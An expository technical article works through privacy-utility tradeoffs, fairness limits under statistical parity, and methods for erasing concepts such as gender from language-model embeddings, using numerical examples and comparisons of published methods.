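When the bit is skewed, an encoder can do slightly better than random blanking. When p and δ are both 0.1, it can reveal X = 0 for eight of every nine zeros and label every other record "unclear", so that half of the unclear records are ones. This keeps 0.269 bits and leaks 0.105 bits. Random blanking leaks 0.121 bits while keeping the same amount, and the general lower bound on leakage is only 0.011 bits. The minimum leakage is again much closer to the upper bound.

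### The Gaussian case

For jointly Gaussian X and S with correlation ρ, Asoodeh and Calmon calculate the leak from releasing X plus independent Gaussian noise. With information in nats, it is

leak = ½ ln[1/(1 − ρ²(1 − e^(−2t)))].

They present this as the funnel restricted to encoders that add Gaussian noise, but their formula for the Gaussian bottleneck, which allows every encoder, simplifies to the same expression. Gaussian noise therefore leaks the maximum possible about S at each level of disclosure, just as random swapping does for fair bits. Restricting the funnel to Gaussian noise excludes the encoders that would make it differ from the bottleneck.

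An encoder based on the digits of X leaks far less about S than Gaussian noise does. Let X and S be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, and let Z be the first decimal digit of the fractional part of X, meaning X minus the largest whole number below it. Z keeps 3.32 bits about X. Given S, X still has a standard deviation of 0.6, which spreads its fractional part almost evenly between 0 and 1. Z therefore leaks at most about a millionth of a bit about S, while Gaussian noise that keeps the same 3.32 bits about X leaks 0.724 bits.

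A finer scale than whole numbers shrinks the leak further, and keeping more digits raises t without limit. Encoders can therefore bring the leak arbitrarily close to zero at every finite t, so the unrestricted funnel is zero. They can't reach exactly zero, because no bounded function of X except the zero function averages to zero for every value of S. Calmon and colleagues' theorem links a near-zero ratio of leak to utility with exact erasure only for finite alphabets, and they warn that it may fail for infinite ones.

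This result also shows a weakness of I(X;Z) as a measure of utility: it gives information in a trailing digit the same weight as information somebody needs. Embeddings, the lists of numbers inside language models, are continuous too, so an erasure function for them is useful only if the information it leaves can still be used.

### A greedy algorithm for larger tables

For tables too large to solve by hand, the greedy algorithm of Makhdoumi and colleagues starts from Z = X and repeatedly makes the merge that most reduces the leak, until every remaining merge would bring I(X;Z) below t. Comparing merges takes little computation because each affects only the terms for the two values involved. Merging values z₁ and z₂, which have probabilities p₁ and p₂, reduces the leak by (p₁ + p₂)H(S | Z ∈ {z₁, z₂}) − p₁H(S | Z = z₁) − p₂H(S | Z = z₂).

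In example (a) with t = 1, merging 1 with 2 removes none of the leak, because both values imply the same S. Merging 1 with 3 removes half a bit of the leak and leaves I(X;Z) at 1.5 bits. Merging 2 with 4 removes the other half-bit and leaves I(X;Z) at 1 bit. The algorithm allows no further merge, so it stops after two steps with Z giving the parity of X.

The algorithm performs poorly on example (b). The only available merge makes Z constant, so for any positive t the algorithm publishes X unchanged and leaks 0.531 bits. Randomly blanking X would leak only 0.531t bits, but the algorithm never randomises.

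On the 1994 census sample, the curves for the smallest and largest leaks are visibly separate, but Makhdoumi and colleagues give no figures for the gap. The released data X have 56 possible values and the private variable S has 14, so some disclosure must be possible with zero leakage, though it may require randomisation. Age group belongs to both X and S, so only gender and education can remain unknown once S is known. With two genders and four education levels, H(X|S) is at most 3 bits, and any disclosure beyond that must leak at least one bit about S for every extra bit.

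### Perfect erasure with a target to predict

Example (a) has a second private disclosure besides parity. Pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 also keeps 1 bit and leaks nothing, so the greedy algorithm's criterion ranks the two equally. Adding a target Y can break the tie. Zhong and colleagues test their method on a source equivalent to example (a), where a yes-or-no Y is "yes" with probability 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for X = 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively.

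The full X provides 0.050 bits about Y. Parity keeps 0.039 of them, or 78 percent, because "yes" has probability 0.35 for odd numbers and 0.15 for even ones. With the other pairing, "yes" has probability 0.25 in both groups, so Z doesn't help predict Y.

If there is no limit on I(X;Z), the best private representation for Y is the solution of a linear program. Here, every value of a private Z must leave S at even odds, so given that value, X must be equally likely to fall in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. The extreme cases are the four pairs with one number from each half. The program's variables are the weights on these pairs, and its solution puts all the weight on {1, 3} and {2, 4}, which is parity.

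A binding limit on I(X;Z) makes the problem nonlinear. Zhong and colleagues' solver alternates between updating the encoder and updating the overall distribution of Z, with penalties for inconsistency between the two and for dependence between Z and S. They prove that it converges to an approximate local solution, which may slightly violate the constraints. The proof assumes that every encoder probability stays above some positive number. Exact parity violates this assumption because some of its encoder probabilities are zero, but noisy parity can satisfy it.

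In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the private representations keep somewhat less information about Y than ordinary bottleneck solutions at the same I(X;Z), a loss they describe as moderate. Their choice of source helps limit the loss, because Z can take only two values and parity is the two-valued representation most informative about Y, even without the privacy constraint. So when the limit on I(X;Z) no longer binds, privacy causes no loss relative to other two-valued representations. The 22 percent loss arises only relative to the full X.

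## Predicting one outcome without knowing a correlated attribute

An employer who screens job applications with a model needs it to predict only one outcome, whether the applicant is suitable. Let X be the application, Y suitability as a human recruiter would judge it, and S which of two groups the applicant belongs to. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires decisions to be independent of S, so both groups have the same acceptance rate. A representation Z of X that is independent of S guarantees parity for every decision based on Z alone. But if recruiters judge the two groups suitable at different rates, no such Z can predict Y perfectly.

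Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate the loss when Y and S are both binary. Let Δ = |P(Y=1|S=0) − P(Y=1|S=1)| be the gap between the groups' rates. If X determines both Y and S, then

largest I(Y;Z) with zero leakage = H(Y) − Δ·H(S).

X alone would give all H(Y) bits of information about Y, so the capability tax is Δ·H(S). Suppose the two groups are the same size, and recruiters judge 60 percent of the first group suitable and 40 percent of the second. Then Δ is 0.2, H(S) and H(Y) are both 1 bit, and the tax is 0.2 bits.

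### An encoder that attains the bound

The construction of Zhao and colleagues gives every applicant a number between 0 and 1. In the first group, suitable applicants get a random number up to 0.6 and the others get a random number above it. In the second group, the dividing line is 0.4. The numbers are uniformly distributed in both groups, so they are independent of group membership. Every applicant with a number up to 0.4 is suitable, and every applicant with a number above 0.6 is unsuitable. Between 0.4 and 0.6, only applicants from the first group are suitable. The uncertainty about Y given the number is therefore H(S) for this fifth of applicants and zero for the rest.

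Only the three ranges matter, so Z can be one of three labels:

| Applicants, as a percentage of their own group | "Suitable" | "Unclear" | "Unsuitable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, suitable | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| First group, unsuitable | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Second group, suitable | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Second group, unsuitable | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Each label covers the same percentage of both groups.

The concavity of entropy shows that no encoder does better. Take any Z independent of S and fix a value z. Let π be the share of people with S = 1, and let a and b be the probabilities that Y = 1, given z, for S = 0 and S = 1. If b ≥ a, the overall probability that Y = 1 is

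(1 − π)a + πb = a·1 + (b − a)·π + (1 − b)·0.

This is a weighted average of 1, π and 0, with weights a, b − a and 1 − b. The binary entropy h is concave and is zero at 0 and 1, so the uncertainty about Y given z is at least (b − a)·h(π) = (b − a)·H(S). If a > b, swapping the groups gives the bound (a − b)·H(S). Because Z has the same distribution in both groups, the average of b − a over z equals the gap between the groups' rates, so the average of |b − a| is at least Δ. Averaging the bound over z therefore gives H(Y|Z) ≥ Δ·H(S). Zhao and colleagues instead prove this inequality using an auxiliary random number.

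The extra average loss depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on Δ. If the second group is only 1 percent of applicants, H(S) is 0.081 bits and the extra loss falls to 0.016 bits, but it is much larger for minority applicants. Among the "unclear" fifth, the best forecast is a 99 percent chance of being suitable, which gives a loss of 0.014 bits for a majority applicant and 6.64 bits for a minority one. Over all applicants, the average loss is 0.003 bits for the majority and 1.33 bits for the minority. The minority's average is worse than the 1 bit loss from a forecast of 50 percent for everybody.

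*On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) gives a bound for more than two groups that is tight whenever the target is binary. The corresponding loss of information about the target is ∫h(F(m))dm for m from 0 to 1, where h is the binary entropy function and F(m) is the share of people in groups whose suitability rate is at least m. With three equally large groups and rates of 30, 50 and 70 percent, F is 2/3 between 0.3 and 0.5 and 1/3 between 0.5 and 0.7, so the loss is 0.4 × 0.918 = 0.367 bits.

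### What the encoder may see

The three-label encoder must use each applicant's group, because it labels some suitable members of the first group "unclear" but no suitable members of the second. If X determines S, the encoder can compute the group from X. Otherwise, access to S can make a large difference.

In the noisy-bit example, where the target is the occupation itself, giving the encoder access to gender raises the information kept from zero to 0.2 bits (from the formula with Δ = 0.8 and H(S) = 1 bit). The encoder publishes the occupation of every male nurse and every female surgeon, but of only one in nine female nurses and male surgeons. The published records then include as many women as men in each occupation, and the other 80 percent of records are blank.

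*Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) extends the total loss of information to every target. If the matrix p(s|x) is invertible, any disclosure about X also reveals something about S, so an encoder that sees only X can't keep information about any target without leaking information about S.

*On Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs for Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (Basciftci, Wang and Ishwar, 2016) compares encoders that are given only the sensitive data S, only the useful data X, or both. Having both is at least as good as having X, because an encoder can ignore S. Having X is at least as good as having S, because an encoder given X can draw an artificial S′ from p(s|x) and apply the S-only encoder to it. The output has the same joint distribution with X as before, but the true S now affects it only through X, so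 it reveals no more about S than the original output did.

Basciftci and colleagues also determine when access to S is unnecessary. The common information of S and X is, in one definition, the entropy of the most detailed variable that someone could compute from either of them alone. If it equals I(S;X), access to S never helps under any measure of utility; otherwise, it helps under at least one. In the four-valued example, S is a function of X, so both quantities are 1 bit. For the noisy bit, the common information is zero and I(S;X) is 0.531 bits.

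Access to the correlated attribute can still be useless for a particular measure when the two quantities differ. Let S be a person's true answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally common, and let X be a survey record of that answer that is blank with probability θ. Publishing only whether the record is blank keeps h(θ) bits of information about X (0.811 bits at θ = 0.25) and leaks nothing about S. *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* (2022) reports that this is the optimum with or without access to S.

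An employer may be unable to use S because the law forbids it or because applicants don't state it. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, study this case for two groups and squared error. Under mild assumptions, the best prediction that satisfies parity depends on an application x through two quantities. One is the expected value of Y given x. The other is proportional to

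P(S=1|x)/P(S=1) − P(S=2|x)/P(S=2),

which measures how strongly x suggests membership of one group. The optimal model therefore estimates the missing attribute and treats applicants differently according to the estimate.

Features irrelevant to suitability can then affect the prediction because they are informative about S. The correction for parity can also reverse the order of two applicants from the same group, which doesn't happen when the model has access to S. In accept-or-reject decisions, an applicant rejected under a lenient standard may even be accepted under a stricter one that admits fewer people. Removing group membership from the input doesn't prevent a model from relying on it, and can raise the tax but not lower it.

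### Allowing some leakage

At the other end of the frontier, Z must determine Y completely. The data-processing inequality then implies a leak of at least I(S;Y), and publishing Y itself attains this minimum. In the hiring example, I(S;Y) is 0.029 bits. Preventing that leak reduces utility by 0.2 bits, about seven times the size of the leak.

If we use the three-label encoder for a random half of applicants and publish Y for the other half, we get the midpoint between these extremes, with 0.9 bits of utility and a leak of 0.0145 bits. A better encoder gives a random half of the "unclear" applicants their correct label, without recording which ones it relabeled. This also keeps 0.9 bits of utility but leaks only 0.0080 bits. The straight line between the two extremes is therefore achievable but not optimal. Zhao and colleagues determine the exact endpoints for binary variables, but not the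 curve between them.

The utility gained per bit leaked is highest when the leak is small. Moving 17 percent of the "unclear" applicants to their correct label leaks 0.001 bits about group membership and recovers 0.034 bits about suitability. For small changes, utility grows in proportion to the number of applicants moved, while the leak grows with the square of that number.

Two papers from 2025 replace zero leakage with a limit. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues allow I(S;Z) to be as large as ε and give the encoder access to X, S and Y. Utility is then at most H(Y|S) + ε, just as I(X;Z) was earlier at most H(X|S) plus the leak. Some encoder reaches this bound when Y determines S and the constraint on I(X;Z) is loose enough. In one of their examples, which uses images of handwritten digits, Y is the digit and S is the set it belongs to: {1}, {0, 2, 3, 6, 8} or {4, 5, 7, 9}. If all ten digits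 are equally common, an encoder can keep 1.96 bits about the digit with no leakage and 2.06 bits with a leak of 0.1 bits. In the hiring example, Y does not determine S, and the bound at zero leakage is 0.971 bits, well above the achievable 0.8 bits.

The other paper assumes that the encoder sees neither S nor the target. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, limit the leak separately for every value of Z:

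Σ (p(s|z) − p(s))²/p(s) ≤ ε² for every z.

Like the worst-case measure of du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, this rules out rare full disclosures. When ε is small, mutual information is approximately quadratic in the changes in the probabilities. For binary S and a loose limit on I(X;Z), the maximum utility is then about ½ε²σ² nats, where σ is a singular value of a matrix built from the joint distribution. The leak is about ½ε² nats, so the utility is about σ² times as large.

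In the paper's binary example, σ is 3.20, so the information gained about the target is about ten times the leak. At ε = 0.02, the formula gives 0.0030 bits of utility, compared with 0.0137 bits in the full data. At ε = 0.05, the largest value in the example, it gives 0.0185 bits, which is more than the data contain, so the approximation has failed. Utility is proportional to the leak here because zero leakage forces Z to be independent of X. The three-label encoder's labels are already useful at zero leakage, so a small leak gains it much more.

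### Predicting a number

For a numerical target Y, such as salary, Zhao and colleagues measure utility by the variance of Y that Z explains, and leakage by the variance of S that Z explains. If X determines both Y and S, and Z explains none of the variance of S, the tax is at least ρ²·Var(Y), where ρ is the correlation between Y and S. This bound is the part of the variance of Y that a linear regression on S would explain.

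They also derive a frontier for partial leakage. If Z may explain a share α of the variance of S, with α no larger than ρ², the share of the variance of Y that it explains is at most

(|ρ|√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))².

With ρ = 0.5, a Z that explains none of the variance of S can explain up to 75 percent of the variance of Y. If Z is allowed to explain 1 percent of the variance of S, this limit rises to 83 percent, and if it is allowed to explain 25 percent, the limit reaches 100 percent. As in the hiring example, the curve is steepest near zero leakage.

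The proof represents the features of X as vectors and bounds how much of their covariance Z can preserve. Zhao and colleagues optimise over all covariance matrices that satisfy the basic constraints, including some that perhaps no encoder can produce, so in general the result is only a bound. It is tight when the features are jointly Gaussian, because each point on the frontier can then be attained with a single linear combination of them. At zero leakage, this combination is what remains of Y after subtracting its linear regression on S. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that the bound is tight more generally.

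It is not tight for the hiring decision. There ρ is 0.2, so the bound gives a tax of 4 percent of the variance of Y, but the three-label encoder loses 20 percent. An exact result that Divol and Gaucher recount explains the difference. When the model has access to S, the smallest extra squared error that parity causes is

the minimum over ν of Σ P(S=s)·W²(ν_s, ν).

Here ν_s is the distribution of the best unconstrained predictions in group s, and ν is the common distribution that parity requires. W² is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared change that turns one distribution into the other. The optimal rule takes a person's percentile within their own group and assigns them the weighted average of all groups' predictions at that percentile.

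Suppose two equally large groups have average predicted salaries of $50,000 and $60,000, and the distributions have the same shape. Parity moves everyone's prediction by $5,000, which adds 25 million to the squared error. The formula ρ²·Var(Y) gives the same figure if the unconstrained predictions are perfect. If both distributions are normal, with standard deviations of $10,000 and $14,000, the extra error is 29 million, because parity must also equalise the spreads. The correlation formula still gives 25 million because it reflects only the difference in means. For yes-or-no outcomes, whose distributions can't simply shift, the transport calculation gives the full 20 percent for hiring.

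### Testing whether a representation is suboptimal

Because the straight line between the two endpoints is achievable, any representation that leaks more than the line allows is suboptimal. Zhao and colleagues turn this into a test. A representation is suboptimal if

I(S;Z)/I(S;Y) + H(Y|Z)/(Δ·H(S)) > 1.

The first term is the leak as a fraction of the leak from publishing Y, and the second is the lost information as a fraction of the loss required for zero leakage. In the hiring example, a representation that leaks 0.02 bits and loses 0.1 bits has a score of 0.69 + 0.5 = 1.19, so a better one exists. A score of 1 or less does not show whether a better one exists. For example, the random half-and-half encoder has a score of exactly 1, but the encoder that moves half of the "unclear" applicants is better. When Z has a limited number of possible values, the error in estimating the score from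 n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The test requires X to determine Y and S, because otherwise an encoder may be unable to reach the endpoints. The inequality H(Y|Z) ≥ Δ·H(S) holds without this requirement, since its proof uses only the independence of Z and S. But it then gives a lower bound on the total loss, part of which would occur even if parity were not required.

Zhao and colleagues incorrectly claim in a footnote that Δ·H(S) is still an additional loss on top of the unavoidable error. In the hiring example, if an application reveals only the applicant's group, it contains 0.029 bits about suitability, so hiding the group can lose at most 0.029 bits, not the 0.2 bits given by Δ·H(S). Their regression results cover the noisy case correctly by replacing Y and S with their expected values given X.

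Zhao and colleagues apply the test to the Adult dataset, from the 1994 United States census, with 30,162 training and 15,060 test records. The target, Y, is whether a person earns at least $50,000, and the sensitive variable is gender. Men make up 67.3 percent of the sample, and 31.0 percent of them earn at least that much, compared with 11.3 percent of women. Preventing all leakage about gender would mean losing about 0.18 of the 0.81 bits in Y, which leaves 0.628 bits. Publishing the true income category would leak 0.037 bits about gender.

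They compare the score from a logistic regression, a linear representation, the hidden layer of a small neural network, and the same network with adversarial training, which penalises information about gender. The test scores in the last column follow from their estimates:

| Representation | I(Y;Z), bits | I(S;Z), bits | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.170 | 0.103 | 6.3 |
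| Linear | 0.171 | 0.109 | 6.5 |
| Neural network | 0.216 | 0.092 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial network | 0.202 | 0.068 | 5.2 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that all four representations are strictly suboptimal. This holds for the logistic and linear representations, because the ordinary network keeps more information about income and leaks less about gender. For the two networks, the conclusion depends on the implausible assumption that census answers determine income. The ordinary network was not trained to hide anything, yet it kept only about a quarter of the information in Y. Much of the distance to the frontier probably comes from unpredictability that no encoder could remove.

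Comparing the two networks avoids this problem. Adversarial training lost 0.014 bits about income and removed 0.024 bits about gender. Randomly blanking the ordinary network's output to reach the same utility would have leaked 0.086 bits about gender, so adversarial training did better than the simplest alternative. But its representation still leaked almost twice as much about gender as the true income category would. None of the four came close to zero leakage, so the experiment doesn't show how much utility a representation with no information about gender would lose in practice.

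The second dataset has 1,823 records of law students, with undergraduate grades as Y and gender as S. Gender explains about 3 percent of the variance in grades, so the formula puts the loss from complete parity at about 0.001 out of a variance of 0.041. The ordinary network explained 0.022 of this variance and the adversarial one 0.018. Adversarial training therefore lost about 0.004, several times the theoretical loss, and only reduced the explained variance of gender from 0.012 to 0.010. Publishing the grades themselves would have explained 0.007 of the variance of gender. This comparison is not conclusive either, because the predictable parts of grades and gender may be more strongly correlated than grades and gender themselves, which would raise the true loss.

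Some forms of adversarial training can't guarantee independence even with unlimited data. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) shows that an adversary that predicts S with squared error detects only changes in the average of S. In the paper's toy example, some components of X are cosines of hidden angles, with a little noise, and the matching components of S are the sines. The cosine approximately determines the size of the sine but not its sign, so the average of S is zero whatever X is. The adversary therefore imposes no penalty, although X and S are strongly dependent.

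## Erasing a concept from language-model embeddings

The hiring encoders kept information about one known target, but a company that distributes a language model's embeddings of texts can't know what its customers will want to predict. Concept erasure addresses this case. An eraser turns each embedding X into a new one, Z, which should preserve everything else about X for later tasks but prevent anyone from recovering a concept S, such as the writer's gender. Utility is therefore I(X;Z), and the goal is the point on the privacy funnel where the leak reaches zero.

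Most erasers leave the language model unchanged. Researchers fit an eraser on embeddings with known values of S, then apply it to new embeddings without labels. Some erasers guarantee protection only against linear classifiers, which add up the coordinates of Z with fixed weights. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) describe protection against nonlinear classifiers as largely an open problem.

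### Linear erasure

An embedding is linearly guarded if no linear prediction of S beats a constant one under any convex loss, such as log-loss or squared error. For a yes-or-no concept, this is true exactly when Z has the same average in both groups. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give formulas for the smallest change that achieves this. If the eraser has access to S, the formula is

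Z = X − Σ_XS Σ_SS⁻¹ (S − E[S]),

where Σ_XS is the covariance of X and S, and Σ_SS is the variance of S. The result is what remains of X after a linear regression on S. For a yes-or-no concept, it shifts the two groups until their averages coincide, without changing their shapes. If the eraser has no access to S, LEACE instead removes a single direction from every embedding.

Two groups can have the same average embedding and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and fall into four equally common clusters. Women's embeddings are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the data are already linearly guarded, but anyone who multiplies the two coordinates learns the gender exactly. A straight line can also classify three of the four clusters correctly, because linear guarding only covers convex losses and the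 number of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.

Linearly erasing S can also make Y harder to predict. Let Δ again be the difference between the two groups' rates of Y = 1, and suppose that among people with the same Y, the average of Z doesn't depend on S. If these averages are m₁ for Y = 1 and m₀ for Y = 0, the overall averages of the two groups differ by Δ(m₁ − m₀), up to sign. They are equal only if Δ = 0 or m₁ = m₀, and in the second case no linear classifier can predict Y. He and colleagues conclude that when Y and S are associated, a linear eraser must either remove the linear signal about Y or leave S linearly recoverable among people with the same Y. In their tests on photographs of celebrities, LEACE left S partly recoverable in this way from the representations of all four image models.

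### Usable information

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, measure protection against a limited adversary with V-information, which counts only what a chosen class of predictors, V, can extract:

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z).

Here H_V(S|Z) is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V attains when given Z, and H_V(S) is the lowest without Z. If V contains every predictor, these are the ordinary entropies, and V-information equals I(S;Z). For a smaller class that includes constant forecasts, V-information is at most I(S;Z). In the four-cluster example, the V-information for logistic regression is zero, while I(S;Z) is 1 bit.

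The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for V-information, so further processing can make hidden information usable. In the example, a linear classifier with four output labels can identify an embedding's cluster, and a second linear classifier can then determine the gender from that label. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a yes-or-no label can't cause this problem if the embeddings are guarded against linear classifiers whose probabilities take only two values.

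The researchers tested this on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short web biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. The embeddings came from BERT, an early Google language model. After linear erasure, logistic regression predicted gender at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the larger group. But when the researchers trained a classifier to choose the most revealing labels, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart revealed much less about gender.

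A predictor can be highly accurate even when its log-loss is close to that of random guessing. Suppose the best predictor in V always gives the true value of a fair bit a probability of 51 percent. Every guess is right, but the log-loss is 0.971 bits, so the V-information is only 0.029 bits. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore also define guardedness by accuracy. If the groups are equally large and no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε, the acceptance rates from any linear yes-or-no classifier differ by at most 2ε between the groups, or 4 percentage points when ε is 2 percentage points.

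### Perfect erasure functions

In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) look for erasers that leak nothing about S and reach the ceiling derived earlier, I(X;Z) ≤ H(X|S). They assume that the number of possible embeddings is finite and larger than the number of values of S, and that no embedding occurs in more than one group (the groups have disjoint supports). X then determines S, so an eraser can treat the groups differently without access to labels.

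The opening example is equivalent to the four-valued source, where pairing each embedding from one group with one from the other reaches the upper bound. The method works whenever the groups' probabilities are the same up to reordering. The eraser assigns the same code z to one embedding from each group, matching embeddings of equal probability. The codes then have the same distribution in every group, and anyone who has both S and Z can recover X.

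If the probabilities differ, the eraser randomises. The designer chooses a common distribution Q for the codes and, for each group, a coupling of the group's distribution P_s with Q. A coupling is a joint distribution that has the two given distributions as its marginals. The information kept about a member of group s is

H(P_s) + H(Q) − H(coupling),

so for a given Q, the best coupling is the one with minimum entropy. Finding it is NP-hard, as *A Tighter Approximation Guarantee for Greedy Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022) notes. A greedy algorithm takes the largest remaining probability in each distribution, assigns the smaller of the two to that pair, subtracts it from both, and repeats. Compton, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier*, prove that for two distributions the greedy coupling has at most (log₂ e)/e ≈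 0.53 bits more entropy than the optimum.

For example, suppose half the people are women. Women's embeddings are a and b, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and men's are c, d and e, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Let Q be the men's distribution, so that men's embeddings stay unchanged and each woman's embedding becomes c, d or e. The greedy algorithm first pairs a with c, then b with d, and has to split e between a and b:

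| Woman's embedding | To c | To d | To e |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, greedy coupling | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| b, greedy coupling | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| a, best coupling | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b, best coupling | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy coupling has an entropy of 1.846 bits, and the best one has 1.571. The women's embeddings therefore keep 0.695 bits with the greedy coupling and 0.971 bits with the best one. For women and men together, the eraser keeps 1.133 bits with the greedy coupling and 1.271 bits with the best one. Neither version leaks any information about gender.

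The ceiling H(X|S) in this example is also 1.271 bits, so the best coupling reaches it. This contradicts Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' claim that no eraser can reach the ceiling when the groups' probabilities are not reorderings of each other. Their argument is valid for deterministic erasers, but the eraser they use for such groups is random.

Under the paper's assumptions, some random eraser always reaches the ceiling. For example, an eraser can output each embedding alongside a decoy drawn at random from the other group, always listing the woman's embedding first. The pairs have the same distribution for both genders, so they reveal nothing about gender, but anyone who learns the person's gender can pick out the real embedding. The paper leaves open the best choice of Q for unequal groups, but any coupling of the two groups' distributions reaches the ceiling.

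The decoy would be a poor design for most tasks. If a nurse's biography appears next to a surgeon's, the reader has to guess which profession is real. An eraser that pairs nurses with nurses has the same I(X;Z) but keeps far more information about profession. As with the trailing digits of a Gaussian variable, I(X;Z) counts useful and useless information alike.

### How close the tested methods came

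Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared their erasers with earlier methods on artificial three-dimensional embeddings, with 10,000 samples from each of two groups. They estimated both information quantities with neural-network classifiers and plotted them against the theoretical bounds:

| Method | Leak about S | Information kept about X |
|---|---|---|
| Linear erasers (INLP, LEACE) | High | High |
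| DCA, a numerical solver for the funnel | High | High |
| Nonlinear erasers (FaRM, KRaM) | Low | Far below the ceiling |
| Perfect erasure function, matching groups | Zero | At the ceiling |
| Perfect erasure function, unequal groups | Zero | Below the ceiling |

FaRM and KRaM are neural networks trained to spread out the embeddings within each group. In the experiment, their outputs collapsed into a small region, which explains the loss of utility. For unequal groups, the perfect erasure function falls short of the ceiling because of the choice of Q and the couplings, since a random eraser could have reached it. Searching over other distributions Q improved the result slightly.

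The experiments on real embeddings measured how well a neural network could reconstruct the original embedding from the erased one. They don't show the distance to the ceiling, because nobody can reliably estimate mutual information between vectors with thousands of coordinates. One test removed religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments, each with 3,072 coordinates. The perfect erasure function leaked less about religion than every competing method, and its reconstruction error was similar to those of FaRM, KRaM and DCA. A classifier trained on the erased embeddings also predicted each comment's toxicity with only a small increase in error.

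### Obliviator

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, doesn't need a list of possible embeddings. It reduces a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary covariance detects only linear relationships, so HSIC adds up the squared covariances between many smooth nonlinear functions of Z and S. The estimate from n samples is

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(K H L H),

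where K contains the similarity of every pair of embeddings, L contains the similarity of every pair of labels, and H subtracts averages. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to asking whether embeddings from the same group are more similar, on average, than embeddings from different groups.

HSIC detects the dependence in the four-cluster example. Let the similarity of two embeddings at distance d be e^(−d²/4). It is 1 within a cluster, 0.368 between neighbouring corners and 0.135 between opposite corners. The average similarity is 0.568 within a gender and 0.368 between genders, so HSIC is positive even though both genders have the same average embedding.

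Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. A small neural network transforms the embeddings to lower their HSIC with S while keeping their HSIC with the original embeddings and with the previous round's embeddings high. If labels for a target Y are available, the network also keeps the HSIC with Y high. Akbari and colleagues call this version supervised.
2. An eigenvalue calculation finds the functions of the new embeddings that covary most with the things to be kept, among functions that have no covariance with S. The values of these functions are the input to the next round.

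The alternation matters in practice, because when the researchers trained a single network on the same objective, the accuracy of gender predictions fell at first, then oscillated without reaching chance level.

Simai and colleagues criticise the HSIC terms meant to preserve information. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation of Z, but HSIC depends on the chosen similarity function, so maximising it can favour embeddings that fit this function over ones that retain more information. Their method uses HSIC only to remove S. It trains a second network to reconstruct X from Z and S, which pushes H(X|Z,S) towards zero. If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of S, then I(X;Z) equals the ceiling H(X|S). The proof assumes that X combines S with other content independent of S, and it doesn't guarantee that training finds such a Z. On BERT embeddings of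 Bias in Bios, the method had a better tradeoff than both versions of Obliviator, although it used no profession labels.

### Curves of task accuracy against recoverable gender and race

After every round, Akbari and colleagues used the best accuracy among ten adversaries to measure how much information could still be recovered. Three adversaries were neural networks, and seven were support vector machines, which classify an embedding by its similarity to training examples. Chance level is the larger group's share, which is 53.7 percent for gender in Bias in Bios. Two other datasets contain tweets, whose label for race is either African-American English or Standard American English.

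Obliviator brought the adversaries close to chance on all three datasets. With BERT fine-tuned for the target task, the best earlier method left the adversaries' accuracy 14 points above chance for gender and 12 and 13 points above for race. With an unmodified BERT, the gaps were 8, 12 and 9 points. Obliviator also had higher task accuracy than the earlier methods at every level of recoverable gender or race. At one intermediate stage, classifiers could predict profession from the fine-tuned embeddings of biographies with 85 percent accuracy, and gender with about 60 percent.

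The last few percentage points of the adversaries' accuracy take the longest to remove. Completely erasing gender from unmodified BERT embeddings took 483 seconds without profession labels, and 324 of those seconds went into reducing accuracy from 60 percent to chance.

An experiment on tweets varied the correlation between race and sentiment. In the 80 percent version, African-American English makes up 80 percent of happy tweets and 20 percent of sad ones. In the 50 percent version, race and sentiment are independent. The embeddings came from DeepMoji, a model trained on emoji in tweets, and the entries show sentiment accuracy in percent:

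| Accuracy of race predictions | 50% version | 60% version | 70% version | 80% version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

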